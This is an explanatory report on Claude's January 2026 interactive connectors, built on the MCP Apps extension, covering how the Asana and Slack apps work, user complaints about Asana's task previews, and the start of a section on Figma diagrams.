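# What the launch apps in Claude's January 2026 interactive apps release let users do

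## What Anthropic released and how an app appears in the chat

Claude is an AI assistant from the American company Anthropic. People mostly use it by typing questions or requests, which Claude answers in the same conversation. On 26 January 2026, Anthropic began letting users open working parts of other companies' software inside the conversation, where they could click, edit and send things without switching browser tabs.

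Anthropic's announcement, *Your favorite work tools are now interactive connectors inside Claude* (2026), lists nine launch apps. Teams use Asana and monday.com to manage projects, Slack to send messages, and Box to store files. Canva and Figma are for design work and diagrams, Amplitude and Hex are for analysing data, and Clay is for researching companies and finding sales contacts. Anthropic said another app, from the business-software company Salesforce, was "coming soon".

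The Decoder's *Anthropic brings Asana, Figma, Slack, and more tools directly into Claude* correctly reports that nine apps launched. Bishop (2026), in *Anthropic Launches Interactive Tool Integrations Inside Claude AI*, reported on launch day that there were ten but listed only nine. The tenth was presumably Salesforce, though Bishop describes it as still to come. Anthropic's help page *Use interactive connectors in Claude* lists only eight apps as currently interactive and omits monday.com. That looks like an oversight, since monday.com appears both in the January announcement and among the apps Anthropic upgraded in November.

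Early coverage called the feature "interactive tools" or "interactive apps". Anthropic now calls it "interactive connectors", and its launch post uses the newer term throughout.

### From a text answer to a working interface

A connector lets Claude read from or act in an outside service once the user has authorised it. Claude already had connectors before January, but it answered in text. Techzine's *Claude becomes a unified interface for workplace apps* describes these earlier connectors as one-time calls that ran in the background and reported back. A user who asked for a change in another service got a sentence saying that Claude had made it, and had to open that service to see the result.

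An interface makes hardly any difference when the user wants a single fact, such as a date or a total, because a sentence is still the best answer. It makes more difference when the answer is large or needs correcting. The blog for the underlying standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), gives the example of a tool that queries a database and returns perhaps hundreds of rows. Claude can summarise them, but the user may want only last week's rows, then the same rows in order of revenue, then the details behind row 47. That takes three more prompts and three more waits in a text conversation, but only a few clicks in a table with clickable headings.

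The standard, called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), is open and lets AI applications connect to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 and, as Techzine reports, transferred it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. MCP reduces the number of links developers have to build. Connecting six assistants to nine services would take 54 custom links, but if all fifteen parties follow one standard, each builds its own side once.

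The service's side is an MCP server, a program that offers Claude a set of tools and is usually run by the app's maker. A tool is one named operation, such as searching tasks or sending a message, and a tool call is one request from Claude to the server to carry it out. Read tools only fetch information, while write tools create, change, send or delete something.

Before 2026 the standard let a server exchange only text and structured data with an assistant. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) proposal for interactive interfaces, an AI application that received the figures for a chart had to work out how to draw it, and its developers would have needed drawing code for every specialised kind of data a server might send. With MCP Apps, the extension of the standard that the January release is built on, the server supplies the interface along with the data.

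### One request, step by step

As a made-up example, suppose a small firm plans to launch a product on Monday 2 March 2026, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Research runs from 2 to 6 February, writing from 9 to 13 February, work on the product page from 16 to 20 February and testing from 23 to 25 February. That leaves two spare working days before the weekend. The firm's manager keeps the plan in Asana and wants to ask Claude which jobs are still open.

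The manager first has to connect the two accounts. In Claude's directory of connectors, those with an interface have an "Interactive" badge. The manager selects Asana, logs in to the firm's Asana account and authorises the link. Anthropic says the interface uses the same permissions as the connector and is on by default. The manager can later select "Disconnect", which Anthropic says signs Claude out of the service.

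Once connected to the MCP server, the Claude app gets a list of the server's tools before anything appears on the screen. Each entry includes a tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs the tool needs. If the tool has an interface, the entry also includes the interface's address on the server.

Now the manager types the question. Claude compares it with the descriptions, picks a tool that fetches a project's tasks, fills in the inputs and sends the tool call, after asking for approval where the settings require it. The server looks up the tasks and returns them as data. The Claude app also fetches the interface, a small web page in HTML and JavaScript. It can do this even before the tool call, because the page is only a template. A task board's template can be the same for every customer, and the tasks arrive separately.

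The app then displays the page inside a sandboxed iframe, a frame within a web page that the browser isolates from the rest of the page. In the Model Context Protocol documentation, the Claude app is the "host" and the page in the frame is the "view". The view sends the host an opening message, and the host replies with details of the setting and of the functions it supports. Once the view has the task data, the manager sees a board of the research, writing, product-page and testing jobs.

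The code inside the frame may be enough to sort or filter tasks that are already on the board. Ticking off a task also requires a change in Asana, so the view sends a message to the host, the host passes it to the server as a tool call, and the server changes the record. If the manager marks the research as finished, colleagues who open Asana in their own browsers will see it as finished too.

A click can also make the view post a follow-up message in the conversation or quietly add to the information Claude has when it writes its next reply. The maintainers of MCP say the model therefore "stays in the loop, seeing what users do", though Claude sees only what the developer has set up the app to share. In the sample code on the Model Context Protocol blog, the app has to send Claude an explicit update, for instance that the user selected option B. If a developer leaves out such updates, the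 manager could filter the board down to the late tasks, ask Claude about "these", and get an answer about the whole board.

The interactive interface is an addition to the ordinary connector. Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts, the plans for organisations, can switch off the tool calls that produce an interface, and the connector will still answer in text.

### Where MCP Apps came from

Others had put apps inside chats before Anthropic did. MCP-UI, a community project created by Ido Salomon and Liad Yosef, had developed ways for an MCP server to deliver an interface, and companies such as Shopify and Postman had adopted it. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI introduced apps in ChatGPT on 6 October 2025. According to TechInformed, OpenAI built its Apps SDK, which developers use to make those apps, on MCP as well.

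By the autumn of 2025 there was good evidence that the idea worked, but there was more than one way of doing it. This was a nuisance for developers, because a server written to one set of conventions might not work in an assistant that followed another. On 21 November 2025, MCP maintainers at OpenAI and Anthropic, together with the creators of MCP-UI, proposed a common version. They limited it to HTML pages in sandboxed frames and left other kinds of content, including external web addresses, for later. They also told developers to return a meaningful text answer from every tool that has an interface, so that the tool would still be useful in an assistant that could not display one.

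On 26 January 2026, the day of the Claude launch, the maintainers released MCP Apps as the first official extension of the standard. It lets a developer write an app once and have it run in several assistants. At release these were Claude, the open-source assistant Goose and the preview edition of Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code, with ChatGPT due the same week. The Decoder's *MCP Apps, the Model Context Protocol's first official extension* reports that JetBrains, AWS and Google DeepMind had signalled interest. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Postman now also support MCP Apps, though support varies by assistant.

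OpenAI's engineers had already helped write the standard when Bishop wrote on launch day that it remained to be seen whether competitors would adopt it.

### Who could use the apps, and on which devices

MacRumors' *Claude AI Now Lets You Use Slack, Figma, and Canva* and TechInformed both report that the apps were available at launch only on the paid Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans, and only on the web and in the desktop app. Anthropic's launch post no longer shows these original terms. It is still dated 26 January, but Anthropic has since edited it to list the Free plan, the mobile apps and a product called Cowork.

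Engadget's *Anthropic beefs up Claude's free tier* reports that Anthropic let free users connect Claude to external services in February 2026. They presumably gained the interactive apps at the same time, since the interface comes with the connector by default. On 25 March 2026, the Claude apps for iOS and Android began to display live charts, diagrams and other interactive content in the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

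It is less clear when the apps reached Cowork, the part of Claude that carries out longer jobs with some independence, for example by reading and editing files in a folder the user has chosen. Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview on 12 January 2026, two weeks before the interactive apps, and said when it launched the apps that they would come to Cowork soon. The edited post says that they are "now available" there but gives no date. This matters less now because Anthropic began to merge Cowork and Claude's chat on 16 September 2026. In the new version of Claude, which went first to Pro and Max users, everything that Cowork does is available from any conversation.

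### Whole apps beside the chat

The January apps gave Claude users selected parts of each service, such as a chart, a board or a draft message. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic went further by letting its partners embed their apps directly in Claude. *Working with Claude Sheets, Whiteboards, and Interactive Connectors* (2026) announced the change, along with Anthropic's own spreadsheets and whiteboards.

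The fullest independent account, the German *Claude arbeitet jetzt direkt in Asana und Canva* (Cornelißen, 2026), describes how an Asana board, a Canva design or a Smartsheet table opens next to the conversation or over the full screen. Claude then makes the changes the user asks for, and they appear in the app as Claude makes them. For Notion and Confluence, two services for shared documents, the complete editor opens under the user's own login.

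Users also no longer have to begin with a question. They can open a supported app from Claude's navigation menu and pin it to the sidebar. The manager in the example could start the morning on the launch board and type to Claude only when something needed changing. A pin works only in the browser where it was set, so one that the manager sets on the web will not appear in the desktop app.

With interactive connectors, Claude can take only the actions that the connector's developer has made available to it. The manager may therefore be able to press a button in the embedded app that Claude cannot. This differs from "computer use", which Anthropic released as a research preview in March 2026 and in which Claude points and clicks its way around the user's screen.

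The upgrade reached only some of the nine January apps at first. Cornelißen reports that Anthropic initially named Asana, Canva, Carta, Dropbox, monday.com, Smartsheet, Vercel and Webflow, with further examples from Adobe, Atlassian, Box, HubSpot and Notion. Figma was still working on its version. These lists include four of the original nine apps, and Amplitude, Clay, Hex and Slack are not mentioned as embedded apps.

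Cornelißen reports that the new functions are open to every plan, including Free, but are a public preview and still reaching users gradually. They require the web or desktop version of Claude with the new interface and are not yet available in the phone apps. Only connectors with a "Verified" listing in Anthropic's directory may embed a whole website. Anthropic says its marketplace has more than 9,000 connectors and plugins, but that total includes community-built entries and does not measure how many apps a user can open inside Claude.

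An app can now take one of three forms. The smallest is the inline card, a compact block within the conversation. It suits a short summary, a confirmation or a single action, such as sending a message that Claude has drafted. The user can read and edit the draft in the chat before anything goes to the other service. The card scrolls away with the messages around it.

A side panel keeps the app open next to the chat, so the user can type a request on one side and watch the result on the other. The full-screen view gives the app nearly all the space and keeps only the box for typing to Claude, so it is better for editing a document or studying a detailed plan. The invented firm could use a card for the message announcing the launch, a side panel for moving tasks around while discussing them, and a full-screen view for checking the whole schedule from 2 February to 2 March.

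Users cannot always choose the form in which an app appears. Each developer decides which forms a connector supports, and Anthropic warns developers in its design guidelines that the side panel is unavailable in some organisations and some conversations. Users also cannot tell from the form how much of the service an app includes. A full-screen view may contain the service's entire website, or one large chart that its developer made for use in Claude.

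Since 12 March 2026, Claude has been able to draw its own charts and diagrams in a conversation without an outside app. Anthropic calls these custom visuals. If a connected service has an interface that fits the request, Claude uses it; otherwise, Claude draws a visual itself. The two can look alike in the chat, but a timeline that Claude has drawn for the March launch has no link to the firm's Asana account, so moving a date on it would not change the real plan.

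## Asana: turning a conversation into a project plan

The basic unit of work in Asana is the task, which can have a description, an assignee, a start date, a due date and subtasks. Teams usually group tasks into a project and divide the project into sections, such as one for each stage of the work. If one task has to wait for another, the team can record a dependency between them. A portfolio groups several projects so that a manager can follow them in one place.

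Asana can display a project as a list, a board or a timeline. The timeline, Asana's version of a Gantt chart, shows each task as a bar running from its start date to its due date, with lines between dependent tasks. Asana draws the timeline automatically from the task dates, so it is accurate only if those dates are.

### Drafting a project in Claude

When users connect Asana to Claude, they choose a workspace, the shared area that holds an organisation's projects. According to Asana's help page, the app works with every plan from Personal to Enterprise+. However, people who use Claude through a team account need an Asana administrator to approve the app for the whole organisation, and the Starter plan does not let administrators do this.

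The user can start with a rough idea, a long discussion with Claude or a finished document. In Asana's launch walk-through, the user uploads documents about a worldwide customer initiative, and Claude turns them into a draft project. The draft appears in the chat as an editable preview and does not yet exist in Asana. The user checks it, asks Claude for changes and presses "Create project" to add it to Asana, where colleagues can open it like any other project.

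Some of Asana's sample prompts contain much less detail. One asks for a product launch campaign with four named sections and leaves Claude to come up with all the tasks. A user who starts with a prompt like this has more reason to read the preview carefully.

Suppose the manager of the example firm has not yet put the March launch into Asana. The manager pastes the plan into Claude and asks to review the project before Claude creates it. Claude might draft a content section with research and writing, a website section with the product page and testing, and a section for launch day. The manager sees that testing has no subtasks, asks for one to try out the payment form, and presses the button once to create the project, its five tasks and the subtask.

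The manager probably has to make a second request to set the order of the tasks. Asana's *MCP Tools Reference*, its list of tools for Claude and other assistants, says the project preview supports sections, tasks, subtasks and formatted descriptions, but does not mention dependencies. Once the project exists, the manager can ask Claude to make each task depend on the one before it, which takes four links.

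The links show how a delay would affect the rest of the plan. If research finishes two working days late, on 10 February, writing moves to 11–17 February, the product page to 18–24 February and testing to 25–27 February. The firm can still launch on 2 March, but with no spare days.

### Could users see a timeline in the chat?

Anthropic said in its launch announcement that users could "build and update project timelines in Asana". Claude's account on X posted the same day that users could "build and see" timelines, in a post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Claude's MCP Apps Update Reveals Live Slack, Figma and Canva*. TechRadar's *Claude just became a real productivity hub* says users could adjust an Asana timeline "with live visuals".

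Claude can build a timeline by entering the dates from which Asana draws one. It is much less clear that users could see the timeline in the chat, let alone drag its bars around. Asana offers three interactive tools, which preview a project, preview a task, and display the results of a task search. Asana does not mention a timeline when describing any of them. One sample prompt in Asana's walk-through asks Claude to show a project in Asana "so I can see the full timeline", which would be an odd request if the timeline were already in the chat. Most likely, the preview showed the tasks and users had to open Asana for the timeline.

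By late March 2026, a user had reported that changes to start dates in Asana did not save, even though the request appeared to go through. Due dates worked normally. The report is in *[New] V2 MCP server now generally available!*, a thread on Asana's forum about the new version of its MCP server. The user did not name the assistant involved, but Claude connects to the same server.

This is a serious fault for a timeline, because a task with only a due date has no length. The example plan would appear as five marks, on 6, 13, 20 and 25 February and 2 March. The gap between 20 and 25 February contains three days of testing, and the next gap contains the firm's two spare working days. Both gaps are five days long, so the manager could not tell from the timeline which one had room for a delay.

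The problem seems to have been temporary. After Asana updated its tools in April, a user in the same forum thread reported that the server now supported start dates for both new and existing tasks.

### Finding tasks, checking progress and assigning work

For existing projects, the interactive search lets users find tasks by text, assignee, project, completion status and a range of start or due dates. The manager in the example could ask for unfinished tasks due by 20 February and get a list that includes research, writing and the product page. Asana also offers a more advanced search that covers comments and custom fields, but it has no interactive display and requires a Premium account.

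Claude can request a status overview of one or more projects or portfolios from Asana. Asana finds them by keyword, so the user does not need to know which project holds the relevant information. It returns their details, current status updates, task summaries and any flagged blockers. The overview includes only what the team has recorded in Asana, so it would omit a supplier delay that nobody had entered.

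Asana warns that an empty task count means the server could not retrieve the number, not that the project has no tasks. If Claude missed this, it could tell a manager that a busy project had no tasks left.

Claude can update Asana as well as read from it. It can post a status update marked green, yellow or red, add comments, and assign tasks to people. One of Asana's suggested prompts asks Claude to assign new tasks based on who owns similar work. This is a reasonable first guess, but those people may already have too much to do. Asana dropped its tools for allocations, which record how much of a person's time a project takes, when it replaced its MCP server, and its current tool list has none. The manager should therefore check the assignments before relying on them.

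### Why users objected to the preview

Asana released the new server, V2, in February 2026 and planned to shut down its predecessor, V1, on 11 May. According to Asana, testers had found that V1 had too many tools. Tool descriptions take up space in an assistant's context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. Asana merged some tools and removed others, cutting the total by more than half.

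V2 also limited each session to one workspace. With V1, assistants had wasted time looking up which workspace to use, sometimes after a failed attempt. The limit prevented this and created a security boundary, but it was inconvenient for people who used several workspaces. A program director for two non-profit organisations wanted to reach both from one Claude conversation, and a user at a software company had dozens of workspaces.

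When Asana announced its Claude app on the forum, one user objected to the previews. The user said it was great "in some cases" to see a new task in Claude and make changes, but in other cases they had been giving Claude some information and walking away while it marked old tasks as complete and created new ones. Now, the user complained, Claude would only prepare a preview and wait for a click.

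Other users thought something had broken. In *create_task missing from Claude connector (MCP) as of today*, they reported that the tool for creating tasks had disappeared overnight, and several disconnected and reconnected their accounts. John Baldo of Asana apologised and said the company had accidentally removed the tool from V1 while updating V2. Asana restored it, but this did not help people using the official Claude connector with V2, where the preview was deliberate.

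Baldo later confirmed in the same thread that users could create Asana tasks in Claude and ChatGPT only through the preview. If a user asked for a task without a preview, the assistant would say that it could not create one.

The preview also did less than the tool it replaced. Users reported that they could not choose a project for a new task or create subtasks. One company's marketing team planned product launches in Notion, while its designers worked in Asana. Claude had been copying the designers' assignments into Asana as tasks and subtasks, which the team would now have to do by hand. Another user wanted Claude to read meeting transcripts and add the resulting tasks to an existing project, which the preview did not allow either.

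Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, could not create Asana tasks or projects. It used the same official Asana connector as Claude and kept calling the interactive tools, even though many people run it in a terminal, a text-only window that cannot display Asana's interface.

Some critics would have disliked even a perfect preview. One wrote that an assistant should do tasks in the background, and that anyone who wanted Asana's interface could go to Asana. Another, whose AI agents worked without supervision, wrote that they "cannot and should not wait for UI input". A confirmation button doesn't help such agents, because nobody is there to click it.

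### Eleven clicks for one task

The most detailed complaint came in early April from Michael Kenning, who ran system administration at a grocery chain with more than 20 shops. His team of 15 planned its work in Asana. With V1, Claude could create 15 to 20 tasks in under two minutes, assign them, fill in fields such as effort, and link the ones that had to happen in order.

V2 required a separate confirmation for each task. Kenning calculated that a parent task with ten subtasks would take 11 clicks, even when the user had already told Claude exactly what to create, and called this "patronizing to power users". The extra clicks probably would not have prevented many mistakes either, because someone approving 11 items in a row from a list they have just written is likely to stop reading them closely.

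Kenning also noticed that V2 seemed to have no tools for setting dependencies, so even a user who was happy to click 11 times could not have Claude put the tasks in order. Kenning's team needed to replace equipment and upgrade software on many devices before it could move a central security system, so a task list without dependencies would leave out the most important part of its plan.

Kenning was also not persuaded by Asana's argument about the number of tools. Kenning wrote that too many tools might confuse an assistant that had to interpret a vague question, but not one whose user had named the tool to call. Naming a tool does help the assistant choose, but this answers only half of Asana's argument, because the descriptions of all the other tools still take up space in the assistant's context window.

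Kenning asked Asana to restore the dependency tools, keep a way to create subtasks without confirmation, publish its plans, and let administrators turn off the previews. V1 was due to shut down in five weeks, which left the team little time to rebuild its system or find another.

Baldo replied that Asana had improved V2, but not all of the improvements were available in Claude and ChatGPT yet. In the meantime, people who could add a custom connector could go back to V1. This stopgap was workable but awkward, because Asana was telling people to move to V2 while sending those who needed a basic function back to the V1 server, which it was about to close.

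### What changed on 13 April

On 13 April 2026, Asana gave Claude a tool for creating tasks directly, `create_tasks`, alongside the preview. It could create many tasks in one call and put them in a project, in a section or under a parent task. A companion tool, `update_tasks`, could add and remove dependencies. Users had to start a new conversation before Claude would find the tools.

Asana also used the tools' descriptions to instruct Claude to use the direct tool when the user wanted several tasks or asked it to act without a preview. Users who never wanted the preview could disable it in Claude's settings. This gave Kenning most of what was requested in the April post, but not a published plan of future changes.

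After the change, creating a project still required the preview in both Claude and ChatGPT, ChatGPT users still needed it for tasks, and Claude Code still tried to open interfaces in the terminal. Another user later reported in *mcp__asana__create_tasks persistent server error with Claude Code* that the direct tool worked the first time in a project and then failed on every later attempt, although updating and deleting tasks still worked.

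Even so, the update won back some critics. One user in the V2 thread listed the restored functions and said their organisation could now move from V1 without losing anything critical, but complained that the uncertainty had led the team to look seriously at Asana's competitors.

Others asked for ways to attach files, to place a task at a particular point in a section, and to read the newest comments on a busy task, since the server returned the oldest ones first and stopped at a limit. Asana's current list includes a tool for reading a task's activity, including comments, which may solve the last problem. Claude can also read attachments now, but Asana still lists no tool for uploading them or setting the order of tasks within a section.

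### Confirming each item or acting in bulk

Asana now lists 44 tools: 25 for reading, 16 for writing and the three interactive ones. One user's list from the early days of V2 had only 15, so Asana has added back much of the breadth it set out to remove. The *Asana* page in Anthropic's directory advertises "30+ tools" but lists 15, including the three previews but not `create_tasks`. Asana notes that the selection varies between assistants, but the page is probably out of date, since direct creation became available in Claude in April.

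Claude can create or update up to 50 tasks in one call. It can also create a project directly, with sections and tasks, which it could not do in April. The task preview now lets the user choose a project and section and include subtasks. Kenning's 11 items might therefore fit in a single preview with one button.

Going by the current descriptions, Claude should create tasks and projects immediately unless the user asks to preview them. In March, users could not skip the preview. The manager in the example should ask for one before creating a new project, partly because Asana assigns a directly created project to a default team if the request doesn't name a team.

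Claude also has an approval setting that controls whether it may call a tool, separate from the preview button that creates the task. Tom's Guide's *I used Claude for work and it completely changed my workflow* tells readers to set interactive tools to "always allow" or "needs approval", then press "create task" when the preview appears. Direct creation has no preview button, so if the user has also chosen "always allow", Claude can add 50 tasks without the user clicking anything.

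That is what Kenning wanted, and it makes sense for someone who has already written out the tasks. The risk is greater when Claude has to work them out from a document. A preview lets the user correct a misread date before anyone else sees the plan. With a direct call, the wrong date may appear in 50 tasks at once, and although Claude can correct them just as quickly, colleagues may already have started to rearrange their work.

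A bulk call can also partly fail. If Asana creates 47 of 50 tasks and rejects three, Claude needs to retry only those three, because repeating the whole call could create 47 duplicate tasks. With updates, a task that Asana reports as failed may still have some of its changes. Asana therefore tells developers to check the failures before retrying.

Asana still requires confirmation for changes to who can see or use a project. Claude must show the user the effects and get explicit approval before it adds members, makes a project public or changes its default access. A compulsory check makes more sense here than for creating an ordinary task, because the user can delete an unwanted task but can't undo the disclosure of a confidential plan once people have read it.

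### Working on the board itself

With the November 2026 upgrade, the example manager could keep the Asana board open beside the chat, ask Claude to move testing back a day, and see the card change without asking for another search. Cornelißen mentions a board but not the timeline view that the launch post promised, so it is still unclear whether users can see an Asana timeline inside Claude.

Claude still has to ask before it changes the board, unless the user has permanently allowed that kind of action. Cornelißen advises organisations to reconsider such standing approvals now that Claude can rewrite project plans directly. People who turned off confirmations in the spring to avoid clicking through previews may have forgotten doing so and will see Claude's changes only after it has made them.

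## Slack: drafting, previewing and sending messages

Slack is a workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce. Each organisation has a workspace, where most conversation happens in channels. Anyone in the workspace can join a public channel, but only invited members can join a private one. People can reply to a message in a thread, which keeps the replies together, or send each other direct messages.

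Anthropic's *Claude and Slack* (2025) announced a Slack connector for Team and Enterprise customers only on 1 October 2025, and described it as a way for Claude to search Slack. Pro and Max subscribers got the connector on 26 January 2026, the day the interactive apps launched, so they received search and the new message composer together. Free users may still not have it, since Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Slack* limits the connector to paid plans.

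### From a search to a sent message

Suppose the manager of the example firm wants to tell everyone about the launch on 2 March. The manager asks Claude to find out what the team has agreed and to write an announcement for the general channel. Claude searches Slack, opens the most relevant thread, reads the replies and writes a draft.

The draft appears in the chat in a message composer, where users can edit it "with a live preview" before sending it (Slack, 2026). The manager might notice that Claude has given 25 February, the day testing ends, as the launch date. They could then correct the date, check the channel and send the message without opening Slack.

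Colleagues see the message under the manager's name because the manager has authorised Claude to post on their behalf. Bok AI Lab's tutorial *MCP for Slack* warns that these messages look identical to ones the user typed, and recommends signing automated posts when the difference matters. A signature seems unnecessary on an announcement the manager has read and edited, but would be more useful on a daily summary that Claude posts with little checking.

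Mentions may work differently in messages sent from Claude than in messages typed in Slack. According to Slack's *Formatting message text*, when an app's message mentions someone outside the channel, Slack does not notify that person or offer to add them. This probably applies to messages from Claude. If it does, the manager could thank a designer by name in a channel the designer has not joined, and the designer would not be notified.

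### Why the preview shows Slack's formatting

AI assistants usually format text in Markdown, where double asterisks make words bold and single asterisks make them italic. Slack uses its own notation, mrkdwn, where single asterisks make words bold. Their link syntax also differs. A message that displays correctly in an assistant's reply can therefore be misformatted in Slack.

According to Slack's *Markdown block*, a language model's Markdown "can get lost in translation", and developers can have Slack convert it. The conversion turns headings into bold text and images into links but does not support tables. If Claude had set out the launch schedule as a table, the manager would probably need to turn it into a list.

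Even instructions written for Claude have mixed up the two notations. Anthropic's *Slack Messaging Best Practices* (2026), part of a plugin for Claude, called for mrkdwn in all Slack messages. An apparently later copy switches to standard Markdown and correctly lists single asterisks as italics, but further down it still recommends single asterisks to make names and dates bold. If Claude followed that advice, the launch date would appear in italics, which the manager would see in an accurate preview.

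Posting to the wrong channel can be much worse than a formatting mistake, because people may read the message within seconds. The manager could correct a mistaken task in Asana before anyone opened it, but would have less time in Slack. Slack's list of tools for Claude and other assistants includes none for editing or deleting a sent message, so the manager would have to go to Slack to remove it.

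A message sent by mistake is more disruptive if it contains a group mention, because "@here" notifies everyone active in a channel and "@channel" notifies all its members. The Bok AI Lab advises users to tell Claude not to use either while testing. It also warns people with several workspaces to check which one they are connecting, since Slack's authorisation page defaults to the one they last logged in to.

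### Four things Claude can do with a message

Claude users can easily confuse previewing a message with saving it as a draft, or sending it now with scheduling it. The tool names below come from *Slack MCP server*, a catalogue page by Speakeasy, which sells software for managing MCP connections.

| Action | What happens to the message | Tool | When Claude users got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview in Claude | It appears in the chat for editing, and nobody else sees it | The message composer | 26 January 2026 |
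| Save a draft in Slack | It waits in the user's "Drafts & sent" until the user sends it | `slack_send_message_draft` | Probably by late February 2026 |
| Send now | Slack posts it immediately | `slack_send_message` | By 26 January 2026 |
| Schedule | Slack holds it and posts it at the chosen time | `slack_schedule_message` | Probably by mid-May 2026 |

Slack describes drafting as a way to format and preview messages inside an AI application, whereas Speakeasy describes a tool that saves the draft in Slack. The same tool may do both. A manager who closes the composer without sending can check "Drafts & sent" to see whether the text was saved.

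The dates for saving drafts and scheduling messages are estimates. The plugin instructions that name the draft tool date from February 2026 or soon after. Speakeasy's list of 13 tools includes scheduling but none of the tools that Slack (2026) added on 13 May, so scheduling was probably added before that date.

Some Claude users may lack both the tool for saving drafts and the one for scheduling messages. Anthropic's *Slack*, the connector's directory page, lists 11 tools, including the one for sending messages but neither of these. This is weak evidence, because the directory's list for Asana is also incomplete. If Claude cannot schedule a message, the manager can paste the text into Slack and schedule it with the arrow beside the send button, as Slack's *Send and read messages* explains.

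Scheduling a message is risky when the news depends on something that hasn't happened yet. If the manager schedules the launch announcement for 9 a.m. on Monday 2 March and the last day of testing, 25 February, reveals a serious fault, Slack will still post it. Slack lists no tool that would let Claude cancel the message, so the manager would have to remember to cancel it in Slack. A saved draft would be safer because it isn't posted until someone sends it.

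Claude can create a canvas, a shared document in Slack, for anything too long for a message. It can also read an existing canvas, add to it or replace its contents. The manager could put the full launch plan in a canvas and link to it from a short announcement. Claude cannot create canvases in free Slack workspaces.

### Finding the right conversation

The accuracy of an announcement depends on the messages Claude finds. Claude has one search tool for public channels and another that also covers private channels and direct messages. Both can find files. Other tools find channels by name or description, and people by details such as their department or job title. After finding a useful message, Claude can read the rest of the thread or channel.

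Slack's May update let Claude read files as well as find them. It also added a tool that lists a channel's members, so the manager can ask who will see the announcement before sending it.

These searches use Slack's Real-time Search API, which lets outside software query a workspace. Without it, a developer might copy a company's messages in bulk and search the copy, which would soon be out of date and would leave the company's conversations on someone else's servers. Slack (2025) had already made bulk copying harder in May 2025 by limiting unvetted apps to one request a minute and 15 messages per request. At that rate, copying a channel of 9,000 messages would take ten hours.

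An app using the new interface searches Slack when a user asks a question, and Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* forbids developers from storing the results. Slack gave selected partners access first and made the interface generally available on 17 February 2026. It also replaced a single permission for all searches with separate ones for public channels, private channels, direct messages and group messages (Slack, 2026). A user can therefore let an app search public channels without giving it access to their private messages.

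Claude only gets results that the user could already see, but private information can still end up in a public message. When someone uses an AI app inside a public Slack channel, Slack restricts the search to public channels. A search from Claude does not start in any channel, so this protection presumably does not apply. Claude could find the reason for a delay in the manager's direct messages and put it in an announcement to the whole firm. The manager should check where the facts in a draft came from as well as whether they are right.

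In workspaces that include Slack's AI search, a query phrased as a question can find messages on the same topic even if they use different words. Otherwise, Slack searches for the words themselves. It treats "plan" and "planning" as related, but a search for "revenue" will not find "profit". If the firm's staff always wrote "go-live", a keyword search for "launch" could miss the whole discussion.

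Slack also sorts results by relevance unless the app asks for the newest first, so an old launch date could appear above the current one. Slack can help by returning the messages before and after each result, which Claude would need to understand a reply such as "Agreed, but let's make it Monday."

According to Slack's *assistant.search.context method*, each search returns up to 20 results, and each user can make about ten searches a minute, with short bursts above that allowed. Fetching another page of results counts as another search. Most workspaces also have a shared limit that starts at ten searches a minute, so several colleagues searching at once could slow each other down. These limits should hardly affect a manager looking for one launch date, but they make the connector a poor choice for reviewing a year of messages.

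### Using Claude inside Slack

The connector brings Slack into Claude. Anthropic also lets people talk to Claude without leaving Slack. The Claude in Slack app, which it announced alongside the connector in October 2025, let users send Claude a direct message, open it in a side panel or mention it in a thread, where it drafted a reply privately for the user to review.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced that app's replacement on 23 June 2026, as a beta for Team and Enterprise customers. An administrator adds Claude to chosen channels and decides which tools and data it can use there. Anyone in a channel can then give it a task by typing "@Claude". Everyone in the channel shares the same Claude, which can remember earlier discussions, schedule work for itself and, if the administrator allows it, follow up on threads that have gone quiet.

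Fortune's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee* (2026) compares Claude Tag to an employee, and the comparison fits in at least one way, because Claude Tag posts in channels under its own name. If the manager asked @Claude in a channel to write the launch announcement, Claude would reply in a thread where colleagues could read the draft before the manager had corrected it. With the connector, the manager can correct the draft privately and then post it as their own.

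In direct messages, Claude Tag uses the person's own Claude account and connectors. It can now also use those connectors for a request the person makes in a channel, but it asks them first.

The change has left the connector's setup instructions unclear. On its help page, Anthropic tells users to install the Claude in Slack app before they enable the connector. But Slack said Claude Tag would start replacing that app on 3 August 2026, and Anthropic has announced Claude Tag only for Team and Enterprise. Pro and Max subscribers may need to try connecting to find out whether they still have to install the app first.

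### What Tom's Guide tested

Amanda Caswell tried Claude with three of the January apps for the Tom's Guide article *I put Claude inside Slack, Figma and Asana*. In Slack, Caswell was most impressed by Claude's summaries of long threads, which covered what had happened, what people had decided and what still needed attention. Caswell thought these could save teams spread across time zones a surprising amount of time.

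Caswell describes using Claude to write text for Figma designs, such as button labels and accessibility notes. In its January announcement, Anthropic promised diagrams instead. Caswell, who dislikes project-management tools, was also pleased with how easily Claude could maintain Asana by turning rough notes into tasks and writing status summaries.

The article is encouraging about how well Claude reads and writes workplace text, but it is poor evidence about the interactive apps. Caswell does not mention Slack's message composer or Asana's previews, and gives no timings or examples of mistakes. The article also confuses two ways of using Claude with Slack, describing Claude as appearing inside Slack but giving instructions for connecting Slack to Claude.

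Caswell suggests starting with a single project or channel and says users can allow Claude to read specific Slack channels. This advice could give users a false sense of privacy, because the search permissions that Slack documents cover types of conversation, such as all the private channels a user belongs to. Someone who wanted Claude to see one private channel would apparently have to let it search the others too.

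## Figma: making flowcharts and Gantt charts in FigJam

Figma is a browser-based design program used mainly by designers to lay out the screens of websites and apps. The same company makes FigJam, a shared online whiteboard where a team can put up sticky notes, draw shapes and join them with arrows. Teams often use FigJam to work out a plan or process before designing screens.

The Figma app that launched in Claude in January made diagrams in FigJam. Anthropic's announcement listed "flow charts, Gantt charts, or other visual diagrams". The app could chart the steps a customer goes through at a shop's checkout, for example, but it couldn't design the checkout page. Claude could also use the connector to read existing Figma designs and write code from them, which is mainly useful to programmers.

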